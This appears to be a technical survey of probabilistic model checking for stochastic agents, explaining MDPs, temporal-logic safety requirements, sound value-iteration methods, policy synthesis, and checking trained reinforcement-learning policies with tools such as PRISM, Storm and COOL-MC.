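# Predicting and controlling stochastic agents with probabilistic model checking

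## Stochastic agents, models and safety specifications

Probabilistic model checking is a set of automated techniques for computing how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model in which every random event has a probability, and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then accounts for every course of events that the model allows and returns a probability or a yes-or-no answer. Computer scientists devised the first of these techniques in the 1980s for programs that make random choices. Engineers have since applied them to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots, and more recently to agents whose behaviour comes from machine learning.

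In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, such as a delivery robot, a driving program, or a language model that operates software. An agent is stochastic if it can act differently in the same situation. We can predict only how likely such an agent is to take each action, so a useful safety requirement for it must also specify probabilities.

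### Where the randomness comes from

Some of the randomness comes from the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial from numerical rewards and chooses its actions according to a policy, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as a function that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The agent draws its action from those probabilities, much as a language model draws its next word. If the rewards depend only on the situation and the action, some deterministic policy earns as much reward as any other policy. But during training the agent needs to vary its actions to learn what the untried ones lead to, and some algorithms add a bonus for spreading probability across actions. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) points out that the best policy can be random when there is such a bonus.

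An agent that always picked the same action would still get random results. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, list the presence of people, unreliable communication and faulty hardware among the causes. In their example of a robot on a grid, an attempt to drive east out of one cell succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. They also list noisy sensors, which can give different readings of the same situation and so lead the agent to pick different actions.

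### How a policy turns a decision process into a Markov chain

A state describes everything the model keeps track of, such as the robot's position and whether a person is standing in the doorway. A Markov chain is a set of states $S$ and a fixed probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$ in one step. The probabilities out of a state add up to one and depend only on that state, not on what happened earlier. The probability of a sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

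*The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape* (Katoen, 2016) illustrates the idea with a chain by Knuth and Yao that simulates a six-sided die by tossing a fair coin. Each toss leads to one of two next states, some tosses lead back to an earlier state, and the tossing ends at one of six faces. Every face comes up with probability 1/6. This is not obvious because of the loops, but adding up the probabilities of the infinitely many paths to each face shows it.

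A Markov chain has no decisions left in it. A Markov decision process, or MDP, does: in each state certain actions are available, and the action picked fixes the probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of the next state. Written out in full, an MDP is a tuple $(S, s_0, A, P, L)$ of states, an initial state, actions, transition probabilities and labels. The labels attach words such as *goal* or *harm* to states, so that requirements can refer to them. A policy $\pi$ gives action $a$ in state $s$ the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Put the policy and the MDP together and the choices average out:

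$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s')$$

The result is the induced Markov chain. Suppose a robot has to cross a corridor where people walk, and on each attempt it can go fast or slow.

| Action | Reaches the goal | Stays where it is | Collides (*harm*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A policy that goes fast half the time averages the two rows. In the induced chain, the robot gets across on each attempt with probability 0.70, stays put with probability 0.29 and collides with probability 0.01.

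The reachability probability is the probability of ever entering a given set of states, here the single state *harm*. We write it as $x = \Pr^{\pi}(\mathrm{F}\ \textit{harm})$, where F stands for "finally". On each attempt, the robot collides with probability 0.01 and stays put with probability 0.29, in which case it faces the same risk again. So $x = 0.01 + 0.29x$, which gives $x \approx 0.014$. The safety threshold $\lambda$ is the largest value of $x$ that the specification allows. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this policy violates the specification, even though the risk of collision on each attempt is 1%. A realistic model has one such equation for every state, and the next section gives the algorithms needed to solve them together.

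All this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. For an agent with poor sensors, the usual model is a partially observable MDP, in which several states can look alike and the policy can use only past actions and observations. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, illustrates the effect of partial observability with Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to gather all the fruit before a raven arrives. In one variant, somebody steals fruit at random before play begins. The highest probability of winning is 0.666 if the players can count the fruit left on the trees and 0.660 if they can't. The difference is small here, but the computation becomes much harder. No algorithm can answer every question about partially observable MDPs, and tools work with upper and lower bounds.

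### Requirements in PCTL and LTL

Requirements written in plain English are too ambiguous to compute with. For example, "the robot should be safe" might refer to one attempt, one day or the robot's whole life. Temporal logics remove the ambiguity with operators that describe the order of events: F (at some point), G (always), X (in the next state) and U (one thing holds until another does). A bound limits the number of steps, so $\mathrm{F}^{\le 3}$ means "within three steps". The operator P expresses the probability that such a formula holds.

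| Requirement | Notation |
|---|---|
| The probability of ever colliding is at most 1% | $\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.01}[\,\mathrm{F}\ \textit{harm}\,]$ |
| With probability at least 95%, the robot is across within three attempts | $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.95}[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le 3}\ \textit{goal}\,]$ |
| With probability at least 99%, every call to stop brings a halt within two steps | $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\,\mathrm{G}(\textit{call} \rightarrow \mathrm{F}^{\le 2}\ \textit{halt})\,]$ |

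The top line is the practical form of "never reach harm", and can also be written $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\,\mathrm{G}\,\neg\textit{harm}\,]$. An absolute "never" would set the threshold to zero, which few agents in a random environment could meet. The half-fast policy satisfies the middle line, meeting the deadline with probability 0.962, but it fails on collisions. All three lines are assertions that are either true or false. *Property specification*, part of the manual for the model checker PRISM, also describes numerical queries such as $\mathrm{P}_{=?}[\,\mathrm{F}\ \textit{harm}\,]$, for which the tool returns the probability itself.

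Two logics supply this notation. Linear temporal logic, LTL, describes a single run from beginning to end, and P then measures how likely a run of that kind is. It suits requirements about order and repetition, such as inspecting three sensors in any order while staying out of a forbidden area, or returning to the charger again and again. In probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, a P stands directly in front of every temporal operator, so that each piece of a formula is true or false of a state. The collision and deadline requirements belong to PCTL as they stand. The response requirement, with F nested inside G, is in the style of LTL. Its nearest PCTL relative is

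$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}[\,\mathrm{G}(\textit{call} \rightarrow \mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le 2}\ \textit{halt}\,])\,]$$

The two formulas set very different requirements, though they look like paraphrases. The PCTL formula requires a 99% probability of answering each call taken singly, whereas the LTL formula requires a 99% probability of answering every call in a whole run. If a robot halts in time for each call with probability 0.99, independently, and receives a hundred calls, it handles all of them correctly only about 37% of the time. It therefore satisfies the PCTL formula but falls far short of the LTL one. A report that describes an agent as "99% safe" could mean either, so readers need to know which formula was checked.

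### Prediction and control

The two tasks that follow, prediction and control, take their names from reinforcement learning. Prediction "means evaluating a fixed policy" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and control means finding a better one. Textbooks usually define both in terms of expected reward. Model checkers can also compute expected reward, but for safety the quantity of interest is the probability of meeting or breaking a requirement.

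The 1.4% for the half-fast robot was a prediction. Once a policy is fixed, the chain it induces can also be used to check properties the policy was not designed for. Volk and colleagues compute the policy that wins Orchard most often, then check how likely it is to gather all the cherries before the raven arrives. The probability is 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a policy designed for that goal.

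For the corridor robot, control means choosing how often to go fast. If it goes fast with probability $q$ on every attempt, the probability of ever colliding is $0.02q/(0.5+0.42q)$, which stays within 1% as long as $q$ is no more than about 0.316. But at $q = 0.316$ the robot gets across within three attempts with probability 0.941, short of the 95% that the deadline requires. Lowering $q$ makes the robot slower, so no fixed $q$ meets both requirements. A policy with a little memory can meet both by going slow twice, fast on the third attempt, and slow from then on. It meets the deadline with probability 0.975 and collides with probability 0.005. Control can also mean restricting a policy that somebody else has trained. For instance, a shield checks each proposed action against a model and replaces those rated too risky.

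A stronger kind of prediction doesn't require knowing the agent's policy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define an MDP as satisfying a requirement only if the requirement holds under every possible policy. The worst policy for the corridor robot is to go fast every time, which leads to a collision with probability 0.022. Any agent in that corridor would therefore stay below a collision threshold of 3%, even if it were trying to collide. This guarantee is attractive for a neural network too large to analyse, but it holds only if the table lists everything the agent can do.

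### A verified probability is different from a pass rate

Most developers assess an agent by running it many times and counting failures. With a stochastic agent, a long series of runs without failure bounds the failure rate. This qualifies Edsger Dijkstra's objection, quoted in lecture slides from the PRISM project, that "Testing can only show the presence of errors, not their absence." If 299 independent runs produce no collision, the probability of a collision is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million collision-free runs, all under the conditions that the agent will later meet.

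Rare events are not a problem for a model checker, because it computes with the whole model instead of sampling from it. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that covered several Markov chains with more than ten billion states each. A model checker can also cover every policy at once, which no series of tests can do. However, a model includes only what somebody put into it, so it may omit effects of the real floor or camera that a test on the real robot would include. Statistical model checking is a hybrid method that simulates runs of the model and reports an estimate with a stated statistical accuracy. It works best on Markov chains over a limited number of steps, and mistakes in the model affect its results just as they affect those of the exact method.

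An exhaustive check covers only one finite model. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting positions make a self-repairing network algorithm slowest to recover. Model checking supported the conjecture for individual models, but nobody proved it in general until more than ten years later.

### From randomised programs to learned policies

The earliest algorithms checked whether a randomised program meets its specification with probability one. *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) covers programs with several processes, where the specification must hold even under the worst possible scheduling. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) shows how to compute the exact probability that a program without concurrency satisfies an LTL formula, and Hansson and Jonsson introduced PCTL for Markov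 chains. According to *PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024), work on the PRISM model checker began in Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release was in 2001; version 4.10 came out in January 2026. The developers of Storm, another model checker, launched it with *A STORM is Coming* (2017) after five years of in-house use and development. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear move from checking finished designs towards deriving controllers from specifications, most visibly in robotics, along with closer ties to reinforcement learning. Recent work with PRISM includes verifying neural-network policies that choose their actions at random.

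The probabilities in a model of a randomised program or a board game come from the program itself or the game's rules. For a robot among people, someone has to estimate them, and small errors can change the results considerably. With a fair die, the best policy for the board game Orchard wins with probability 0.63. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best achievable probability of winning fell to 0.43 in the least favourable case and rose to 0.80 in the most favourable. The players' own choices have a much smaller effect. An MDP also requires every situation to be specified in advance, whereas Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe autonomous robots as machines that inevitably meet situations nobody could have specified exhaustively.

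A safety claim of "at most 1%" can be the result of an exact calculation on a model that everyone accepts, or a proved bound on a model too large to solve. It can also follow from a theorem about a filter on the agent's actions, or from transition probabilities estimated from data. Other safety claims come from training experiments, years of use in the field, or monitoring the agent as it runs. The figure may be the same in every case, so it is important to ask how it was obtained.

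## Computing a probability and deriving a controller

The robot in the corridor had only one undecided state, so a single equation gave its risk. With two undecided states, the equations depend on each other. Suppose a software agent has a job to finish. In the state *Work*, it can take its next step carefully or fast. The step may finish the job, leave more to do, or cause a slip that the agent notices before any damage occurs. A slip puts the agent in the state *Near-error*, where it can repair the slip or continue without repairing it. The probabilities are made up, and the calculations below treat them as exact.

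| State | Action | Done | Work | Near-error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | careful | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Work | fast | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Near-error | repair | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Near-error | carry on | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

A run ends when it reaches *Done* or *Harm*.

### One equation for each state

Take an agent that picks "fast" half the time and always repairs. Averaging the two rows for Work, each step finishes the job with probability 0.65, leaves the agent in Work with probability 0.295 and causes a slip with probability 0.055. Let $x_W$ and $x_N$ be the probabilities of ever reaching Harm from Work and from Near-error. Then

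$$x_W = 0.295\,x_W + 0.055\,x_N, \qquad x_N = 0.9\,x_W + 0.1$$

Done has value 0 in both equations because the job is over, and Harm has value 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_W = 0.3445\,x_W + 0.0055$, so $x_W = 0.0055/0.6555 \approx 0.0084$. The agent therefore does harm in 0.84% of runs, or 10.8% of runs that start from Near-error.

Larger models work the same way. The vector $x$ contains the unknowns, the matrix $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between undecided states, and the vector $b$ contains the probabilities of moving straight to Harm. Then $x = Px + b$, so $x = (I-P)^{-1}b$. The inverse exists only if a run is certain to leave the undecided states eventually. For example, a state that leads only back to itself has the equation $x = x$, which any number satisfies. Model checkers therefore first search the model's graph for states that cannot reach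 Harm and set their probabilities to zero.

### Approaching the answer from below

Elimination works well for two equations, but for millions, model checkers usually approximate the answer by value iteration, which is PRISM's default for MDPs (*Solution methods and options*). The method starts with a value of 1 for Harm and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones. After $n$ rounds, each state's value is the probability of reaching Harm from that state within $n$ steps.

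For the half-fast agent starting in Work, the first round gives 0, because harm takes at least two steps. The next four rounds give 0.55%, 0.71%, 0.79% and 0.82%. Each round adds the runs that do harm one step later, so the values can only rise towards 0.84%, and stopping early always understates the risk. If the safety threshold were 0.8%, a tool that stopped after four rounds would compute 0.79% and wrongly pass the agent.

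Value iteration usually stops once two successive rounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance, but this shows only that progress has become slow. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example with 21 states in a row. A run starts in the middle and stops when it reaches either end. Each move after the first has an even chance of going one place further out or all the way back to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of finishing at the left end is 1/2. After ten rounds, value iteration has counted only the runs that went straight there, whose probability is $1/2^{10}$, or just under 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped at that point, reported 0.00098 and indicated that the computation had converged. A stopping rule based on relative change did better but still gave only 0.198 after 780 rounds.

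This chain was built to produce the problem. To see how often it arises in ordinary use, Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, ran value iteration on 294 combinations of model and property from PRISM's benchmark collection, with a tolerance of one in a million. The error exceeded that tolerance in 67 of them but was never more than 0.01. In separate work on a simplified model of an error handler, however, they got 0.33 from value iteration and 0.69 from the sound method. Value iteration is thus usually accurate, but its output does not show when it is inaccurate.

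### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration, Haddad and Monmege's remedy, repeats the same computation from above. The second computation starts with a value of 1 in every state except Done. These starting values treat every unfinished run as harmful, so they can only fall. The true probability lies between the results of the two computations, and the method stops when the gap between them is small enough.

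| Round | Lower bound from Work | Upper bound from Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 0.79% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 0.830% | 1.28% |
| 8 | 0.838% | 0.914% |
| 10 | 0.839% | 0.852% |

By the eighth round, the upper bound is below 1%, which proves that the half-fast agent meets a 1% threshold even though the exact probability is still unknown. For the 21-state chain, interval iteration needed 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

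Haddad and Monmege also bound the number of rounds in advance. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose that from every state, whatever the policy, some path of at most $I$ steps leads to an end of the run. Then at least a fraction $\eta^I$ of the unfinished runs ends in any $I$ steps, so after $nI$ rounds the gap is at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$. For the half-fast agent, $I = 1$ and $\eta = 0.055$, which guarantees a gap of at most one in a million after 245 rounds, although 17 are actually enough. For a model with long paths and small probabilities, the guaranteed number of rounds can be extremely large.

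Later methods are designed to reach a sound answer with less computation. *Sound value iteration* computes its upper bounds as it runs, and it was a reasonable alternative to interval iteration in the experiments in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). The method in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs the ordinary algorithm first, then guesses an upper bound and tries to prove it. For the half-fast agent, one could guess 0.9% from Work and 11% from Near-error. Putting these guesses into the equations gives 0.87% and 10.8%. Both values are lower than the guesses, which proves that the guesses are upper bounds. If the proof fails, the method has to guess again, and many retries can make it slower than interval iteration.

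A sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a small omission that affects one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. Computer arithmetic also introduces rounding errors, which can turn a "no" into a "yes" near a threshold, so Kohlen and colleagues round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check all the reasoning from the definition of an MDP to low-level code, and the resulting program ran about as fast as leading unverified tools. The proof about the code guarantees that the bounds are correct, which a user can't tell from the output. It doesn't guarantee that the bounds end up close together, but a user can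 see when the interval is too wide.

### The least and the most harm any policy can do

So far the policy was given. To find the best one, replace the average over actions with a minimum:

$$x_W = \min\{\,0.49\,x_W + 0.01\,x_N,\;\; 0.10\,x_W + 0.10\,x_N\,\}$$
$$x_N = \min\{\,0.9\,x_W + 0.1,\;\; 0.4\,\}$$

These are Bellman equations. Each gives the value of a state when the best available action is taken there, assuming the best choices later on. The solution is $x_W = 0.0020$ and $x_N = 0.102$, with "careful" and "repair" as the minimising actions, so every policy does harm in at least 0.20% of runs. Replacing both minima with maxima gives $x_W = 0.0444$ and $x_N = 0.4$, with "fast" and "carry on", so no policy can do harm in more than 4.44% of runs.

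As in the corridor, the maximum covers every possible agent, so any policy meets a threshold of 5%. The minimum is above 0.1%, so no controller can meet that threshold. Only some policies meet a threshold of 1%, and deriving one that does is called synthesis.

Value iteration and interval iteration also solve these equations, taking a minimum or maximum in every round. Policy iteration starts from some policy, solves its linear equations, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. When it is used to find the most harmful policy, starting from "careful" and "repair", the first revision switches both actions and the second changes nothing. Linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints, can also be used.

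Interval iteration needs an extra step when the agent can choose to stay put. Suppose the agent could also wait in Work, with no other effect. For maximum harm, the upper bound for Work starts at 100%, and waiting preserves that value, so the bound would never fall to the true maximum, which is still 4.44%. A set of states in which some policy can keep a run for ever is called an end component. Before iterating, Haddad and Monmege merge each end component into a single state and delete the actions that only lead back into it. For minimum harm, they treat an end component without harm as safe, since an agent that stays there for ever never harms anyone. In such a model the safest policy never finishes the job, so a harm limit needs a second requirement.

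### Meeting two requirements at once

Let speed be the second requirement. The expected number of steps until the run ends has equations of the same kind, with 1 added for each step taken. For an agent that always repairs and picks "fast" with probability $q$, the two sets of equations give

$$\text{harm}(q) = \frac{0.001 + 0.009q}{0.501 + 0.309q}, \qquad \text{steps}(q) = \frac{1.01 + 0.09q}{0.501 + 0.309q}$$

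| Policy in Work | Probability of harm | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.20% | 2.02 |
| Fast half the time | 0.84% | 1.61 |
| Fast with probability 0.68 | 1.00% | 1.51 |
| Always fast | 1.23% | 1.36 |

A 1% risk limit rules out always going fast. If the agent had to make the same choice every time, it would have to be careful and would need 2.02 steps on average. Mixing the two choices uses the whole risk allowance and saves an average of half a step. The best policy under a constraint can therefore be random, whereas for a single reachability objective some deterministic policy is always optimal.

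Memory could replace randomness in the corridor, but here it only helps in part. Any policy that opens with a fast step has a risk of at least 1.04%, however careful it is afterwards, so a deterministic policy has to open with a careful step. Taking one careful step and then only fast ones gives a risk of 0.72% and takes 1.69 steps, which is still slower than the random policy.

To find the random policy directly, count how often the agent is expected to take each action in a run. Let $c$, $f$, $r$ and $k$ be the expected numbers of careful steps, fast steps, repairs and decisions to carry on. The agent has to enter each undecided state exactly as often as it leaves it:

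$$c + f = 1 + 0.49c + 0.10f + 0.9r, \qquad r + k = 0.01c + 0.10f$$

The 1 in the first equation represents the start of the run. The harm limit becomes $0.1r + 0.4k \le 0.01$, and the quantity to minimise is the total number of steps, $c+f+r+k$. These expressions are all linear, so a linear program can find the optimum, which is $c = 0.452$, $f = 0.955$, $r = 0.100$ and $k = 0$. Dividing $f$ by $c+f$ gives the same probability as before, 0.68. The optimal solution never uses "carry on", even though it was allowed, so always repairing adds no steps under this limit.

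*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) proves that this approach works for any number of reachability requirements. If any policy achieves the required probabilities, a memoryless randomized policy does too, and an algorithm finds it in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. In the paper's example, one action reaches only the first target, with probability 0.6, another reaches only the second, with probability 0.8, and a third reaches both with probability 0.5. Choosing at random among the three can achieve any weighted average of these pairs of probabilities. Later work extended the method to expected costs such as the number of steps.

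The Pareto curve is the outer edge of what is achievable, and contains the policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. In the running example, straight lines connect always careful (0.20%, 2.02 steps) to always fast with repair (1.23%, 1.36 steps), and then to always fast without repair (4.44%, 1.22 steps). The last stretch is a poor trade-off, since it adds 3.2 percentage points of risk to save 0.14 steps. In larger models the curve can have so many corners that listing them takes more than polynomial time, but Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate it efficiently to any chosen accuracy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study that used such curves to weigh collision avoidance, reaching the target and energy use for a mobile robot.

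A limit of this kind applies to the average over all runs. The agent could also toss a weighted coin once, before starting, and then go fast for the whole run in 77% of runs and carefully in the rest. Its overall risk is again 1.00% and its expected number of steps again 1.51, but the fast runs have a risk of 1.23% from the start. Ensuring that no run starts with a risk above 1% takes a separate requirement.

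Expected costs also make sound computation harder. A probability can't exceed 1, so interval iteration can start its upper bound there, but an expected number of steps has no such limit. Baier and colleagues first compute an upper bound from the structure of the model. Their bounds were often far too high, but this added surprisingly few rounds, and the total running time was generally only modestly longer than with ordinary value iteration.

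### Turning a requirement about order into reachability

The equations above compute the probability of reaching a set of states, but an LTL requirement can depend on the order of events, which the states may not record. For example, "at most one near-error in a run" is written $\mathrm{G}(\textit{near} \rightarrow \mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{G}\,\neg\textit{near})$, and the state Work does not record whether the agent has already had a near-error.

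The solution is to build an automaton, a small machine that reads the label of each state in the run and stores only what matters for the requirement. Here it needs three modes: no near-error so far, one near-error, and two or more. The model checker then forms the product of the MDP and the automaton. Each state of the product is a pair, such as (Work, one near-error), and each transition updates both parts. A run breaks the requirement exactly when it reaches a pair with the mode "two or more".

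Let $p$ be the probability that the half-fast agent slips before finishing the job. At each step in Work, the agent slips with probability 0.055 and stays in Work with probability 0.295, so $p = 0.055/(1-0.295) = 0.078$. The first repair succeeds with probability 0.9, after which the probability of another slip is again $p$. The probability of a second near-error is therefore $0.9p^2$, or 0.55%.

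A policy for the product can choose different actions in the same state of the original MDP, depending on the automaton's mode. Suppose a tester wants to see the repair routine at work and asks for runs in which a near-error occurs and the agent still finishes the job. The best policy goes fast until the first slip and carefully afterwards. It produces such a run with probability 9.98%, compared with 9.88% for an agent that always goes fast and repairs. This small gain requires remembering whether a slip has occurred. For a single LTL requirement, the best policy may need finite memory of this kind but no randomness. Etessami and colleagues give an example in which two LTL requirements together need both, because the agent has to toss a coin the first time it reaches a certain state and then stick to the result.

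A requirement such as "return to the charger again and again" is never fully met at any moment, so model checkers generally use a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition depends on which modes recur for ever and which eventually stop. Under any policy, a run eventually settles in an end component of the product with probability one. The algorithm finds the end components in which the agent can satisfy the acceptance condition for ever, which reduces the problem to reaching one of them.

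The automaton must be deterministic, with exactly one next mode for each label it reads. Otherwise, the product would contain choices that belong to neither the agent nor its surroundings. Because of determinism, the amount of computation grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case. However, most practical requirements are short, and plain reachability doesn't require an automaton.

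### The cost of a large model

For a fixed requirement, computation time grows only polynomially with the number of states. However, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) notes that the linear-programming algorithms proven to run in polynomial time are impractical for most MDPs, while the practical ones can be very slow in the worst case. A version of policy iteration that changes the action in one state at a time can need exponentially many rounds. These limits help explain why tools prefer value iteration, which needs little memory and is usually fast.

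The greater difficulty is the number of states. A model with $k$ yes-or-no variables can have $2^k$ states, so each new variable may double its size. Twenty copies of the four-state agent, working side by side, have $4^{20}$ joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. Storing a single probability for each takes almost nine terabytes. This growth is called state-space explosion. Because of it, a method polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the length of the engineer's description.

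Solving the model in pieces reduces computation. Baier and colleagues group states that can reach one another and solve the groups nearest the end of a run first. On many benchmarks this cut the number of multiplications tenfold or more, but the method still stores every state.

Symbolic methods encode each state as a string of bits instead of listing the states individually. They store the transition probabilities in a decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges identical branches. If only one of the twenty agents moves at a time, its probabilities are the same whatever the other nineteen are doing, so the diagram doesn't need a separate copy for every combination. The saving depends on such repetition. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, randomised protocols suit symbolic methods well because their models are highly regular.

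Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues relied heavily on decision diagrams in *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*. Their model follows one sender and one receiver trying to find each other, with a transition for every clock tick. Because the devices are not synchronised at first, there are 17,179,869,184 possible starting configurations. Lecture slides from the PRISM project report that a single model was too large to check, so the researchers split it into 32 Markov chains with an average of 3.4 billion states each, more than 100 billion in total. They then computed the best-case and worst-case expected time and power consumption.

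The number of states is therefore a poor guide to what a model checker can handle. It may handle a very large model that is regular but fail on a much smaller one in which every state has its own probabilities. The values being computed may also differ from state to state even when the transitions repeat, which can cause the same problem. When neither approach works, tools can sample runs and accept a statistical answer. A trained neural network is difficult for symbolic methods because it can assign slightly different action probabilities in every state, leaving little repetition to exploit in the chain it induces.

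## Checking trained policies against a known model

A trained network gives a model checker little repetition to exploit, but it makes much of the model irrelevant. In each state the network picks one action or favours a few, and states reachable only through other actions never occur. The tool presented in *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) takes advantage of this. The user supplies a trained policy and a complete MDP of its environment, written in PRISM's modelling language, and COOL-MC computes how likely the policy is to meet or break a requirement in that MDP.

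### Building only what the policy reaches

The computation has five steps:

1. Start at the initial state of the MDP.
2. Feed the state's variables, such as position and fuel level, to the policy network and read off the action it selects.
3. Look up that action in the MDP and add every state it can lead to, with the probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no more appear. Go no further from a state where the requirement is already decided, for instance because the harm has happened.
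5. Pass the finished Markov chain to Storm, together with a PCTL requirement.

COOL-MC queries the network once per state and doesn't analyse its weights, so the number of layers doesn't matter. But it needs a finite number of states and actions. Systems with continuous positions and speeds require methods that bound the risk instead of calculating it.

In Frozen Lake, one of the test problems, an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice with four holes. Each move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The MDP has 17 states and 152 transitions, while the chain for a trained policy has 14 states and 34 transitions. The policy falls into the water with probability 0.18. Gross (2026) later found in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that no policy can reach the goal on the same grid with probability above 0.822,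 so the trained policy is about as good as possible.

Larger problems show how much the chain can shrink. In another test problem, a taxi must deliver passengers on a 5×5 grid without running out of fuel. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a case study of a blood bank, checks an agent that orders platelets, which keep for only about five days. A companion study, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), covers an agent that maintains three bridges over 20 years on a shared budget.

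| Problem | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |
| Two moving obstacles, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

The saving is smaller when chance can put the agent and its surroundings in more states. A taxi that always takes the same route reaches each corner with the same amount of fuel, so the chain omits all the other fuel levels. In the bottom row, an agent tries to avoid two obstacles that wander over the whole grid. Almost every arrangement can occur whatever the agent does, so the chain keeps 93% of the states.

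Even there, the chain has only a quarter of the full MDP's transitions, few enough for Storm to solve it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP. Building the chain took 52 minutes and solving it took less than four. For a 12×12 grid, COOL-MC spent 110 minutes building a chain with 89 million transitions, and then the check failed.

The requirement also affects the size of the chain. The bridge chain has 27,856 states when the tool checks whether any bridge fails, but 5,174 when it checks whether any falls into poor condition, because it then stops following a run as soon as one does.

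### Policies that keep several actions open

The original COOL-MC handled a stochastic policy by following only its most likely action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) instead keep every action to which the policy gives a positive probability and average over all of them to get the induced Markov chain.

Agents were trained to play three games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. Avoidance is a version of the problem with two moving obstacles.

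| Event | States, likeliest action only | Probability | States, all actions | Probability | Time, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: gets across | 123 | 0.7 | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 | 0.0 | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

With all actions included, each chain had exactly as many states as the MDP. This is expected, because the usual final layer of a policy network gives every action a nonzero probability, so the agent can reach every state that any agent could. Averaging still merged some transitions, cutting their number in Crazy Climber from 385,024 to 270,336. Querying the network takes most of the time. Without a policy, Storm built and checked the full Avoidance MDP in two seconds.

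In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 when the correct figure was 1.0. The correct figure can also mislead, because the requirement sets no time limit. Suppose a game ends only with a collision, and the player makes a fatal move with probability 0.001 at each step. The player is certain to collide eventually, yet 37% of games last more than a thousand steps. Despite this figure of 1.0, Gross and Spieker's agent was climbing about 76 levels per game by the end of training. For a stochastic policy that runs indefinitely, a requirement with a step limit, like the one for Avoidance, is far more informative.

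Exact checks of several agents at once are slightly older than the 2024 study. Gross (2023), in *Turn-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, checks trained agents that take turns in a game of chance. Taking turns keeps the number of choices in each state small, whereas ten agents with four actions each would have more than a million joint actions if they moved at once. Gross tested the method in four environments and checked systems of more than 100 agents, but checking a full battle from the video game Pokémon exceeded the 24-hour time limit. The method follows only each agent's most likely action, so its results for stochastic agents can be wrong in the same way as the first Crazy Climber figure. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, apply model checking to agents that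 cooperate, with or without an adversary attacking them.

### Rare failures and overlooked ones

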